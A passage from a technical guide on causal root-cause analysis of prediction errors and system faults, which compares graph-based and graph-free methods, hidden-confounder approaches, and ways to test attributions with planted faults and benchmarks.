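The river's graph is not a polytree, since rain reaches the inflow both directly and through the soil. A graph with an error node generally isn't one either. Here, the soil water affects the error both through the reading and the forecast and through the inflow. Effects that follow two routes can cancel, so a cloudburst has no effect on the error if the model has learned the river perfectly. On a night with both a cloudburst and an open sluice, the rain may well have the highest score even though the sluice caused the whole error.

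Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, tested score ranking on 735 faults that researchers had injected into three online systems. Score ranking put the faulty component first in only 11% of cases, while two methods that used a graph learned by the PC algorithm did so in 49% and 56%. Score ranking did poorly partly because of ties. When an analyst estimates scores by counting past cases, every value outside the recorded range gets the same score, and after a serious fault many components have values outside that range.

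Pham also describes how an anomaly can grow. Suppose a website calls a database 16 times for each page, and every call is slower than usual by 5 standard deviations. The website's extra delay is 16 times that of one call, but its ordinary variation is only 4 times as large, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The website is therefore 20 standard deviations from normal and looks like the root cause. This doesn't contradict the bound, since 16 slow calls in a row are much rarer than one. The database would also score 20 if we used its average over the same 16 calls, so the ranking depends on how we measure the variables. The same difficulty arises with a river, because soil water accumulates over many hours of rain.

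Pham's own method ranked the faulty component first in 68% of cases, though Pham chose its default settings on the same data. The method combines signs of trouble inside a component, such as high processor use, with signs that other components can notice, such as slow responses. A component affected only by another's fault should show only the second kind. The method thus replaces the graph with a different assumption about how faults spread. Pham reports that internal measurements failed to separate the components in about a third of the cases, and rainfall stations have no obvious equivalent of these measurements.

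### Unknown graphs with loops

Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, assume more about the equations and less about the shape of the graph. Their variables follow linear equations, possibly with loops, and all the equations still hold in the abnormal case except for a large disturbance at the root causes. The method computes

ξ = Σ⁻¹ x,

where x lists how far each variable is from its average in the abnormal case, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data. Apart from a scaling factor, each entry of ξ is the error we would make in predicting that variable by linear regression from all the others.

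Only root causes and their direct causes can have unusual entries. A root cause no longer fits the variables that influence it. Its direct causes also look wrong, because the regression predicts them partly from the root cause. Every other variable still fits the regression's prediction, even if its value is extreme.

For the three sensors with readings of 3, 2.4 and 1.92, ξ is (3, 0, 0), which singles out A. If B's own mechanism had failed in the graph A → B → C, giving readings of 0, 3 and 2.4, ξ would be about (−6.7, 8.3, 0). That would make both A and B candidates, but the method drops any variable whose value isn't unusual, and A's reading was normal. If there is only one root cause and the graph has no loops, the root cause is the only candidate left. With loops, a variable that is both a direct cause and an effect of the root cause also stays on the list. For instance, a slow database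 might make a website repeat its requests, which slows the database further.

The three equivalent graphs have the same covariance matrix, so this method can't distinguish them using data from ordinary days either. It relies on the assumption that few mechanisms failed at once, and only A → B → C explains the readings of 3, 2.4 and 1.92 with one abnormal noise term. If two or three sensors had been disturbed together, the method could identify the wrong one with high confidence. The disturbance also has to be large, because even here A's reading is only 1.8 standard deviations from the value predicted from B, and a gap at least that large occurs by chance on about one day in 14.

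In simulations with 50 variables and no loops, the method was about as accurate as an earlier method that searches through orderings of the variables. It took between 0.1 and 3 seconds on average, while the earlier method took almost 20 minutes. It was more accurate with 100 variables or with loops. On gene measurements from 57 patients with inherited diseases, it clearly did better than ranking genes by how unusual they were. On most of the other real datasets, the methods performed similarly.

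An engineer can't add the error to the list of variables. If the forecast is 3X₂, soil water and inflow determine the error exactly, so Σ has no inverse. Strong correlations can also cause practical problems, and were part of the reason Schkoda and Janzing had to remove more than half of the measurements from one of their datasets. The method therefore has to run on the river's own variables. It can then identify a mechanism that failed that night, but the engineer still needs the forecasting model and some knowledge of how the disturbance spread to find out whether that failure contributed to the error.

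## Hidden common causes and unmeasured root causes

Most of the methods described so far assume causal sufficiency, and none can identify a variable that nobody measured. If the true root cause is missing from the data, they attribute the error to the first measured variable it affects. If a hidden variable influences two measured ones, the fitted equations are no longer causal and can lead an engineer to blame a variable that behaved normally.

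### When the root cause is not in the data

Suppose somebody opens a sluice just above the dam and nobody records it. Of the variables the engineer measures, the sluice affects only the inflow. Causal sufficiency still holds because a hidden variable with only one measured effect is part of that effect's noise term, as Strobl and Lasko (2022) note in *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables*. The attribution therefore correctly points to the inflow's own mechanism, but the engineer still has to find the sluice.

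Schkoda and Janzing call the earliest measured variables that a disturbance reaches the "observable root causes". A single disturbance can have several. For example, an unmeasured warm front that brings rain and melts snow would make both the rain and the inflow look like root causes, and technicians sent to check the two gauges would find them working.

### A sensor fault blamed on the outcome

A hidden common cause can do more damage. Let U, N_X and N_Y be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let

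X := U + N_X

Y := U + N_Y.

U might be the rain over a region, X the reading of a gauge on one stream, and Y the flow in another stream. X doesn't influence Y but helps predict it, and the best forecast of Y from X alone is 0.5X. One day a sensor fault sets N_X to 10 while U and N_Y are 0. The reading is 10, the forecast is 5 and the actual flow is 0, so the error is −5.

An analyst who doesn't know about U sees that X and Y are correlated and assumes that X causes Y. Algorithms that assume causal sufficiency make a similar mistake, according to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), because they represent such a correlation as a link between the two variables. The analyst's regression gives Y := 0.5X + M_Y, where M_Y is whatever remains. The forecast cancels the first term, leaving

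r = Y − 0.5X = M_Y.

The standard deviation of M_Y is √1.5, or about 1.22. A value of −5 is about 4.1 standard deviations from average, so the analyst blames Y. The reading is even more unusual, at 7.1 standard deviations, but it doesn't appear in the formula for the error. A model's inputs can be ruled out as causes of its error if it has learned the outcome's mechanism perfectly, but this model has learned only a correlation.

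With the true equations, the error is

r = (U + N_Y) − 0.5(U + N_X) = 0.5U + N_Y − 0.5N_X = 0 + 0 − 5,

and the whole of it comes from the sensor.

| | Assumed graph, X → Y | True graph, X ← U → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Noise values that day | X: 10; M_Y: −5 | U: 0; N_X: 10; N_Y: 0 |
| Shares of the error, −5 | X: 0; Y: −5 | U: 0; X: −5; Y: 0 |
| Shares of the outlier score, 10.0 | X: 0; Y: 10.0 | U: −4.6; X: 26.9; Y: −12.3 |

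The last row applies the redrawing method of Budhathoki and colleagues, counting errors in either direction. U and N_Y get negative shares because they were exactly average that day, and redrawing them would usually move them away from the average, making a large error more likely.

The two graphs also imply different effects of the repair. According to the analyst's equations, correcting the reading to 0 would change the flow to −5 and leave the error at −5. In reality, the flow would stay at 0 and the error would disappear. Ordinary data would not reveal the mistake, because M_Y is independent of X and the wrong graph fits perfectly. An analyst who made the equally wrong assumption that Y causes X would correctly blame X, but only by luck. If U were recorded, both noise terms could be calculated and the root cause identified.

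Schkoda and Janzing's graph-free method correctly names only X in this case. It scores X at 6.7 and Y at −3.3. Both scores are unusual because the hidden variable links Y to X, but the method drops Y because Y's flow of 0 is normal. If U had been 10, X and Y would both have been 10 and the method would have named both. In general, hidden common causes lengthen the method's list of candidates, which can include any variable connected to a root cause through a chain of hidden common causes, as well as the direct causes of those variables.

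### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

If the fault lasts, the analyst can compare data from before and after it. The usual test is whether each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, has changed. If there is a hidden common cause, this test can falsely indicate that a mechanism has changed.

Suppose the gauge becomes less precise and the variance of N_X rises from 1 to 3. Y does not change. But high readings are now more often due to gauge error rather than heavy rain, so they predict the flow less well. The slope of the regression of Y on X falls from 0.5 to 0.25. An analyst who assumes X → Y concludes that both the reading and the outcome's mechanism have changed.

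The same mistake occurs when explaining a fall in average performance. The model's mean squared error rises from 1.5 to 2. With the assumed graph, Zhang and colleagues' Shapley method would attribute 0.4375 of this 0.5 rise, or seven eighths, to the mechanism relating Y to X, even though that mechanism never changed. It would attribute only 0.0625 to the distribution of X.

Rahman and colleagues use a marker F to explain the problem. F is 0 for normal data and 1 for faulty data, and it has an arrow into each changed mechanism. Here F and U both point to X, so X is a collider. Conditioning on X makes F informative about U, which influences Y.

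Ranking variables by how much their own distributions shifted avoids this problem, but a variable downstream of a severe fault can shift more than a variable with a mild fault of its own.

### Several sets of root causes can fit

If X influences Y and also shares a hidden cause with it, the data may fit either a change in X alone or a change in both. Rahman and colleagues therefore define the answer as a collection of sets, each containing variables whose changed mechanisms could explain the difference between the two datasets. Any larger set that contains one of these sets is also in the collection, because a set may include variables whose mechanisms did not change. The informative sets are the smallest ones, and there can be more than one.

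*Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, which recovers the noise terms whose distributions have changed and matches them to variables. The match is unique unless there are hidden common causes, in which case the method can give only a list of candidates that includes all the true root causes and possibly other variables.

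Sometimes the data can still prove that Y changed. If Y's own mechanism is the same in both periods, F affects Y only through X and is independent of the hidden causes. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. When X and Y each take the values 0 and 1, an instrument must satisfy

P(X = x, Y = y | F = 0) + P(X = x, Y = 1 − y | F = 1) ≤ 1

for every choice of x and y. This is Judea Pearl's instrumental inequality.

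For example, let X be whether a gate is open and Y whether the flow is high. Before the fault, the gate was open and the flow low on 70% of days, so at least 70% of hidden conditions produced a low flow when the gate was open. After the fault, the gate was open and the flow high on 60% of days, so at least 60% produced a high flow when the gate was open. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so if the hidden conditions are as common as before, the flow's mechanism must have changed. If the percentages had been 40% and 50%, we could not have told from this inequality whether the mechanism had changed.

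### Searching for causal models that fit both datasets

Hidden variables impose many other constraints on data, and most are hard to write down. Rahman and colleagues' method, RCA-DCM, tests them indirectly by trying to build a causal model that satisfies them all. To test a variable Y, it trains one model to reproduce the normal data and another to reproduce the faulty data. Each mechanism is a neural network, and variables that share a hidden cause receive the same random input. The two models must use the same mechanism for Y, but every other mechanism may differ. RCA-DCM then measures how much the models' output differs from the datasets.

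If no such pair of models can fit the data, Y must be a root cause. If a pair does fit, Y may or may not have changed. With the less precise gauge and a graph that allows for the hidden rain, the test would prove that X changed but would be inconclusive about Y. The method searches once for each variable instead of once for each possible set. In practice no trained model fits exactly, so RCA-DCM ranks the variables by the remaining mismatch.

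The proof requires sufficiently flexible networks, data already sorted into normal and faulty periods, and a causal graph that contains every true link, including the hidden ones. Extra links are allowed. The hidden variables must have the same distribution in both periods, so a change in a hidden variable counts as a change in each measured variable it directly influences. Even under these conditions, the method can establish only some of the root causes. Recovering all of them requires also assuming that every set that fits the data contains all the true root causes.

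Rahman and colleagues tested RCA-DCM on two experimental online shops, with 125 injected faults in each. Top-1 accuracy is the proportion of faults for which a method ranks the faulty service first.

| Shop | RCA-DCM | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Sock Shop | 0.880 | 0.752 |
| Online Boutique | 0.776 | 0.712 |

The lead on Sock Shop is statistically significant, but the leads over the two closest competitors on Online Boutique are not. RCA-DCM received no map of which service calls which and used a generic graph in which every other service influences the one being tested and a single hidden variable influences them all. The results are encouraging for engineers without a graph, but they don't show how much a correct graph would help.

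A more direct test of hidden causes used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with 38 variables and a known causal graph. In 52 experiments, the researchers disturbed one variable and then either kept it in the data or removed it. When they kept it, RCA-DCM identified it as the root cause in 88% of cases, and the best competitor did so in all of them. When they removed it, the correct answer became the set of variables it directly influences. RCA-DCM recovered the whole set in 85% or 87% of cases (the paper gives both figures), and the best competitor did so in 73%. When the set had more than one variable, RCA-DCM recovered all of it in 63% of cases. The scoring uses the true number of root causes to set how many top-ranked variables to check, but an engineer wouldn't know that number.

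### Learning a graph that allows for hidden variables

When nobody can specify the hidden links, an algorithm can try to learn them, but it needs further assumptions. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that several hidden-variable explanations can fit the same distribution.

Suppose a third measured variable, Z, influences X, as a local shower over the first stream might. If X influenced Y, Z would normally be related to Y too, so if Z and Y are independent, X doesn't cause Y. A similar variable that influences Y can rule out Y causing X, which leaves a hidden common cause as the explanation for the correlation. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm uses patterns of this kind and returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which represents all the graphs compatible with the independences it found.

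| Link in a PAG | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X influences Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither influences the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| X ○→ Y | Y doesn't influence X, but X may influence Y or only share a hidden cause with it |
| X ○–○ Y | The data don't settle which influences which |

In a time series, a variable's own past can serve as Z. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) uses this in LPCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common causes. Slowly changing series are difficult because most of their variation carries over from earlier values, which hides the weaker signal of a shared cause. LPCMCI therefore identifies some direct causes early, holds them constant in later tests, and repeats the process. It assumes faithfulness, relationships that stay the same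 over time, and no loops.

Gerhardus and Runge tested LPCMCI on three years of daily flows at three stations in the Danube basin. The Iller joins the Danube above the Danube station, and the Isar joins it below. The correct graph therefore has an arrow from the Iller to the Danube and no direct influence between the Isar and either of the others, although weather may affect all three. In its main configuration, LPCMCI found the correct arrow with four of five settings for the number of preliminary rounds, and a hidden common cause of the Iller and the Isar with all five. But with two settings it also drew a physically impossible arrow from the Isar to the Danube. Gerhardus and Runge note that heavy rain probably violates the assumption of stable relationships. Reiser's separate evaluation, *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (2022), found LPCMCI much better than chance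 but far from optimal. LPCMCI was weakest on delayed effects between variables, which matter when water takes hours to reach a dam.

Yokoyama and colleagues acknowledge that CD-RCA, their method for attributing prediction errors with a learned graph, assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the measured variables have no hidden common causes. They suggest replacing PCMCI with LPCMCI and combining it with bounds on causal effects, but they didn't test this. The rest of CD-RCA would also have to change, because it needs an equation and a separate noise term for every variable, whereas LPCMCI returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which can leave the direction of some causal links undetermined. If two variables share a hidden cause, their noise terms are dependent, and redrawing them one at a time creates combinations that the real system may never produce.

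### Bounding what the data cannot identify

*Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (Caetano, Arone and Maciel, 2026) introduces PAG-RCA, which works directly with the PAG. It pools the normal and faulty data, adds the marker F, and runs FCI with the restriction that nothing influences F. It then scores each variable by how much switching F from 0 to 1 changes the variable's distribution, given its possible direct causes. If the PAG and the data determine this change, the score is its average size. Otherwise, PAG-RCA computes a lower and an upper bound for each probability in each period, and the score is the larger of the shift in the lower bound and the shift in the upper bound, averaged over the values of the possible causes.

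Suppose a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6 in normal operation and between 0.3 and 0.9 during the fault. The score is 0.3, but the true probability could have been 0.4 in both periods. If the bounds are 0.2 and 0.6 in both periods, the score is 0, although the probability might have risen from 0.2 to 0.6. Bounds make it possible to rank every variable, but a high score based on them doesn't prove that a mechanism changed, and a score of 0 doesn't rule it out.

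The exact scores can also be positive for a variable whose mechanism hasn't changed. Nothing influences F, so setting it to 1 is equivalent to selecting the faulty data, and the score is still a before-and-after comparison. With the less precise gauge, the PAG prevents the mistake. Y's distribution is the same in both periods, so FCI can infer that X doesn't influence Y, and PAG-RCA compares Y without conditioning on X. But if X influences Y and also shares a hidden cause with it, X remains a possible cause of Y, and the comparison can wrongly give Y a positive score.

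PAG-RCA assumes faithfulness and looks for a single root cause, whose direct causes stay the same during the fault. On memory leaks in Sock Shop, its top-1 accuracy was 1.00 for one service, 0.60 for two others, 0.20 for the payment service and 0 for the user service. Caetano and colleagues write that the bounds placed the root cause among the top three candidates for the payment and user services. Their table supports this for the user service, but shows a top-three accuracy of only 0.20 for the payment service, where all three competitors reached 0.80. In simulated power failures, PAG-RCA identified the first line to fail in 48% of cases on a small grid, compared with 46% for the best competitor, and in 43% on a larger grid, compared with 21%.

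These results can't be compared with those for RCA-DCM. Both papers tested a method called BARO on memory leaks in Sock Shop, but its average top-1 accuracy was 0.48 in one paper and 0.16 in the other.

Neither paper tested the errors of a prediction model. An engineer who used either method to find a changed mechanism would still have to work out whether the change had made the model worse. Both methods also need many faulty observations, so they can't explain a single bad night. In one simulation, RCA-DCM found all the root causes in 63% of cases with 1,000 normal and 1,000 faulty observations, but in only 27% with 100 faulty ones.

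### Scores for a single case

In 2022, Strobl and Lasko published a data-driven method that finds root causes in individual cases and accounts for hidden variables. They study patients and define a root cause as a variable whose noise term raises the probability of a diagnosis, as measured by its Shapley value. Their method predates PAG-RCA, which Caetano and colleagues describe as the first data-driven root-cause method to account for hidden variables.

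The Extract Errors with Latents (EEL) algorithm assumes linear equations and non-Gaussian noise. It regresses each variable on others and subtracts the predicted part only if the remainder is independent of the predictors. This recovers the noise terms when there are no hidden common causes. When there are, some of the recovered terms still contain hidden variables and the noise of other variables. EEL links any two terms that share such a component. A term's score measures a causal effect if the term has no links. Otherwise, it measures only how well the term helps predict the diagnosis.

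If the noise in the sensor example had a different shape, EEL would detect that the remainder M_Y depends on X, so it would leave both variables unchanged and link them. Under Strobl and Lasko's initial definition, each variable would then get half of the error, −2.5, because neither value alone implies that the forecast was wrong. These scores don't identify the sensor, but the analyst can see from the link that neither score should be treated as causal.

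In simulations with 15 variables, Strobl and Lasko scored each method's rankings of root causes on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 100,000 cases and a fifth of the variables hidden, EEL scored 0.938 and the next-best method 0.811. With 1,000 cases, the two scored about the same. With no hidden variables, EEL did slightly worse than methods that assume there are none. The comparison favours EEL because the researchers computed the correct rankings from the mixed terms that EEL estimates, not from the true noise terms. The results therefore show that EEL estimates its own scores well, but not that it finds the true root causes.

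At the dam, EEL's warnings might apply to almost every variable, because the same weather reaches all seven rainfall stations. Adding a record of that weather, such as radar rainfall estimates, could remove many of the links.

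## Testing an attribution before acting on it

The shares in an attribution add up exactly even when the causal graph is wrong, so an engineer can't tell from the sum whether the attribution is right. She has to test it, starting with the graph, because everything else depends on the graph.

### Can the data reject the graph?

A causal graph implies that each variable is independent of everything except its effects once we hold its direct causes fixed. An engineer can test each of these independences on data from ordinary nights. Some graphs, such as the river graph, have an arrow between every pair of variables. They imply no independences, so no independence test could contradict them.

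A large graph may imply thousands of independences, and some will fail their tests even if the graph is right. At the usual 5% threshold, about one true independence in 20 fails by chance, and the rate can be higher because no general test keeps its nominal error rate for every kind of data. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, 2023) therefore compare the graph with shuffled versions of itself. They leave the arrows in place, reassign the variables' names at random, and count how many of the implied independences the data violate. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how many violations to expect from a graph of the same shape that is unrelated to the data. If at most 5% of the shuffled graphs have as few violations as the original, the original fits the data better than chance.

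The comparison is informative only if shuffling changes what the graph implies. For the chain A → B → C, two of the six possible arrangements (33%) keep B in the middle and so imply the same independence. Eulig and colleagues allow only 5%, so they would not call this graph falsifiable. They call a falsifiable graph "corroborated (but not verified)" if it does better than its shuffled versions, and falsified if it doesn't.

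The three real datasets in the paper have widely accepted graphs, which describe proteins in cells, the fuel consumption of cars, and 39 services in a cloud application. The data violated 8%, 50% and 22% of the independences that these graphs imply, respectively. Anyone who expected only 5% to be violated would have rejected all three graphs, yet each graph had fewer violations than at least 95% of its shuffled versions.

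Passing the test proves little about any particular arrow. Graphs that imply the same independences pass or fail together, and an extra arrow reduces the number of independences that could fail. A graph can also be better than chance and still contain many mistakes. In simulations, the test consistently rejected graphs only when they had about one and a half times as many mistakes as the true graph had arrows. On the real datasets, it consistently rejected graphs with half as many mistakes as arrows.

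Failing the test also doesn't prove that an arrow is wrong. A hidden common cause can violate an implied independence even if every arrow is right, and with very few observations the true graph may not do better than chance. For a learned graph, the test is partly circular, because many algorithms choose arrows to fit the independences in the same data. Even so, two of three algorithms produced graphs of the protein data that were not significantly better than chance. DoWhy includes the test, which took under an hour for 200 variables. The engineer should leave the forecast and the error out of the test, because exact formulas make independence tests unreliable.

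She can also test the equations. The noise values recovered from ordinary nights should be independent of one another. If they aren't, an arrow may be wrong, a common cause may be missing, or the equations may have the wrong form. For instance, if the river's deviations grow with its flow, the recovered noise will vary more on wet nights even if every arrow is right. Independent noise doesn't prove the graph is right either. In the faulty-gauge example, the wrong graph passed this test perfectly and still attributed the error to the stream.

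### Planting a fault

The engineer can next test the method on errors whose cause she knows. She takes the record of an ordinary night, changes one variable, reruns the forecasting model, and applies the attribution method to the new error. She repeats this over a few hundred nights and a range of fault sizes, and counts how often the changed variable ranks first. This scoring was not possible for the real errors in the dam study, because nobody knew their causes.

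How much the result proves depends on the kind of fault. Suppose she makes the soil sensor stick at 40 on an average night. The river doesn't respond to a sensor, so the inflow stays at 60, the forecast rises to 120, and the error is −60. A real fault would have produced the same record, whatever the true graph is. If she instead adds 40 units of rain, she has to use her own equations to compute the soil water (40) and the inflow (140), which give a forecast of 120 and an error of +20. If the equations are wrong, the artificial night is wrong in the same way, and the method will look better than it is. The rain test shows only whether the method could detect such a storm if the graph were right.

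She should also plant two faults at once, and include nights without any fault to see how often the method still gives a high-confidence cause. It is also useful to shuffle the columns of the data and check that the ranking stays the same. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, found that one published method listed the variables in the order of the input file in all 30 cases they tested, because an update to a software library had removed a function that the method needed. The program reported no error, and its output looked like any other ranking.

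### Repairing the suspect

The most direct test is to repair the suspected cause and see whether the error shrinks. If the cause is a faulty reading, the engineer can substitute a measurement from a second sensor and rerun the program the same day. If it is a lasting change, she can correct it and watch later errors, much as Zhang and colleagues retrained their intensive-care model with more older patients. She can't undo a cloudburst, but she can reset its noise in the fitted equations. Doing so removed the whole error in the four-case example, but it can't test the equations because the attribution relies on them too. Even a successful repair doesn't show there was only one cause, because when two faults combine, undoing either may remove most of the error.

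Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, used repairs to test a graph whose arrows show which kinds of error lead to others. They studied agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. They drew candidate arrows from annotated records of failed runs, where one kind of error tended to come before another and make it more frequent. To test an arrow, they had a language model rewrite the step that contained the earlier error, then continued the run from that step, keeping all tool results at their original values. One language-model judge confirmed that the earlier error was gone, and another checked whether the later one still occurred. An arrow passed if the later error disappeared in more than 15% of the repaired runs.

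On the first of two benchmarks, the researchers could rerun the agent, and 12 of 13 arrows passed, including one from formatting errors to mishandled context. The second benchmark contained only recorded conversations, so a language model wrote the continuations. There, 11 of 23 arrows passed, and the judge recorded the effect as unobservable in about 70% of trials.

Rerunning a repaired case gives much better evidence than finding that two errors often occur together, but 15% is a low threshold. Every selected run contained the later error, so a rerun could only remove it or leave it in place. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these errors would probably have disappeared without a repair. Rerunning the same cases unrepaired would show how many. An arrow could also pass with only one verified repair, and GPT-4o both wrote the repairs and judged them. Random variation is not a problem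 for a forecasting program that always gives the same output for the same inputs, unless the repair involves retraining, because two training runs can produce different models.

### Changing the data, the graph and the method

The engineer can refit the equations on a few hundred resamples of the data and record how often each variable ranks first. This measures only the uncertainty from limited data. Using the wrong graph in the faulty-gauge example would still put the stream first in nearly every resample. If the method is randomized, she should also vary the seed. Hu and colleagues ran one method with three seeds on the same 90 failures, and its accuracy was 27%, 13% and 22%.

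She can test how much the attribution depends on the graph by listing the arrows that knowledgeable people dispute, removing or reversing each one, and repeating the attribution. In the earlier example with three sensors, the main suspected cause was A, C or B, depending on the graph, and averaging those results would hide the disagreement.

Z-scores are a useful comparison because they don't require a causal graph. If the variable with the most extreme z-score is also the one the causal method ranks first, the conclusion doesn't depend on the graph. If the causal method ranks another variable first, the engineer should be able to identify the arrow in the graph that accounts for the difference and explain why the most unusual variable just got its value from variables upstream.

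SHAP applied to the loss shows how the program's inputs affected the error. With the average night as the reference, the stuck sensor's reading gets +3,600, because a typical reading would have removed the error. On the night with planted rain, the soil-water reading gets −6,000, because its high value brought the forecast closer to the actual inflow. But the sign doesn't always show whether a sensor is faulty. On the bad night, a working sensor that read 30 and a broken one stuck at 50 would each have got −2,700.

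### What benchmarks with known faults have found

Researchers have tested root-cause methods mostly on online services, where they can break a component on purpose. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 735 failures from two online shops and a ticket-booking system, each with 12 to 64 services. The researchers recorded each system running normally, then overloaded a service's processor, made it leak memory, disrupted its network traffic, or put a bug in its code. PetShop, another benchmark, has 68 failures of one application under four traffic patterns.

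Hu and colleagues ran 16 methods on these two benchmarks and a third. The table shows how often some of the methods ranked the true cause first, averaged over applications or traffic patterns. CIRCA tests whether each variable departs from the value predicted from its direct causes. RCD searches for mechanisms that changed. Counterfactual attribution is the redrawing method of Budhathoki and colleagues. BARO ranks variables by how far they moved from their normal median.

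| Method | Causal? | RCAEval, first release (375 cases) | RCAEval, second release (270 cases) | PetShop (68 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCA | Yes | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| RCD | Yes | 0.34 | – | 0.34 |
| Counterfactual attribution | Yes | – | – | 0.21 |
| BARO | No | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Largest z-score | No | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Ranking by correlation | No | – | – | 0.64 |

Choosing the variable with the largest z-score did about as well as CIRCA on both releases of RCAEval, but CIRCA did better on PetShop. A simple correlation ranking supplied with PetShop had the best average on that benchmark, although its lead over CIRCA could be due to chance.

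BARO's score fell sharply because the second release also recorded disk activity. For the two shops, BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 158 of 180 cases, whatever the fault was, though the true cause was usually still in the top three. The choice of data file mattered as much. RCAEval supplies two tables of measurements for the same Sock Shop failures, and CIRCA scored about 32 percentage points higher than RCD on one table and about 10 lower on the other.

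Hu and colleagues found that one method's lead over another was usually reliable if it was larger than its standard deviation across applications. Of 15 such leads between published methods, 14 held on every application, while six of the eight smaller leads reversed on at least one.

Service faults may be unusually easy to find, since an overloaded processor shows up in its own usage figures. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* compares them with 98 faults in water distribution, water treatment and building systems. The true cause was among the 15 measurements with the largest upward deviation in 98% to 100% of service cases but only 35% to 64% of industrial ones, often because the faulty component's reading switched state, dropped or didn't change. Methods that ranked sensors on a learned graph put the true cause first in at most 21%, 11% and 10% of cases in the three industrial systems, compared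 with 21%, 19% and 15% for the best simple statistic. Learning the graph from several days of normal operation didn't help.

A language model did somewhat better, ranking the true cause first in 33%, 21% and 15% of cases when given summary statistics for up to 15 candidates. Adding a written description of the system raised the result for buildings to 28% but lowered the result for water treatment to 15%.

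These industrial results concern graphs learned from data, so they are weak evidence against graphs drawn by people who know the system. Causal chambers such as the light tunnel allow a cleaner test because their graphs are known and researchers can deliberately hide a common cause, as Rahman and colleagues did.

Broader evaluations also give reason for caution. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) tested 21 causal methods and concluded that they needed improvement before people could use them effectively. Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, still describes their practical effectiveness as unclear.

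### From faulty services to prediction errors

These benchmarks measure how well methods find a faulty component, without involving a prediction model. A good forecasting model can account for a storm's effect, so an extreme variable is less likely to be the cause of a large forecasting error than of a slow website. The good results for z-scores may therefore not apply to forecasting errors. The poor results for learned graphs probably do apply, because a river's graph is no easier to learn than a shop's.

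RCAEval's cases also differ from the forecasting errors an engineer has to explain. Each case has one fault planted in a monitored service, with many measurements recorded while the fault lasts. The engineer has chosen her case because the error was large. She may have only one row of data, and the cause may be something nobody measured. Faults planted in her own data are therefore a better guide to accuracy than any published score. The practical problems with seeds, extra columns and silent failures apply equally to her work.

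### A procedure

1. Write down the question and choose a method from the table.
2. Draw the graph, mark the disputed arrows, and list possible causes that nobody measured.
3. Test the implied independences and the recovered noise. Correct the graph if there is a good reason to, but don't adjust it until it passes.
4. Plant faults about as large as the suspected one, and count how often the method finds them.
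5. Run the attribution on the real case, then repeat it over resamples and rival graphs. Compare the result with z-scores and SHAP of the loss.
6. Inspect or repair the leading suspect, starting with the cheapest if several are close, and rerun the model.

| Question | Method | If nobody trusts the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model predict this value? | Marginal SHAP | The same |
| Did a reading make the loss larger? | SHAP of the loss | The same |
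| Which events made so large an error possible? | Redrawing the noise terms | z-scores, as a list of suspects |
| What accounts for the size of the error? | Dividing the error among the noise terms, against a stated reference case | Correcting doubtful readings and rerunning the model |
| What lowered average performance? | Shapley values of mechanisms, with the gain from each repair | Cai and colleagues' split between the inputs and their relation to the outcome |

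If a hidden common cause seems likely and there are data from before and after a lasting fault, RCA-DCM or PAG-RCA can suggest which mechanisms changed. Neither method can suggest whether those changes affected the model's errors.

Whoever reports the result should include:

- the quantity that the method divided and the reference case; for SHAP, also the source of the substitute values, one of the choices that Sarpong and Commey want studies to state
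- the graph, who drew it or which algorithm learned it, and the disputed arrows
- the data file, its columns, the software versions and the seeds
- the suspects that nobody measured
- how often each variable ranked first, separately for resamples and for rival graphs
- the success rate on planted faults, and the results from z-scores and SHAP of the loss

The team should report several possible causes instead of one if plausible graphs rank different variables first, or if the top variables switch ranks between resamples. The list should include every variable that ranks first under a graph the team can't rule out. If most of the error is attributed to the outcome's own noise, the team should report that the cause lies in the outcome's mechanism, its measurement, or something unmeasured that affects it.

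Sometimes the right conclusion is that the analysis found no root cause. This applies if the method missed planted faults of similar size, or if the graph failed its tests and nobody can propose a better one. It also applies if every noise term was within its usual range, as in the run of ten heads, because then there is nothing to repair.
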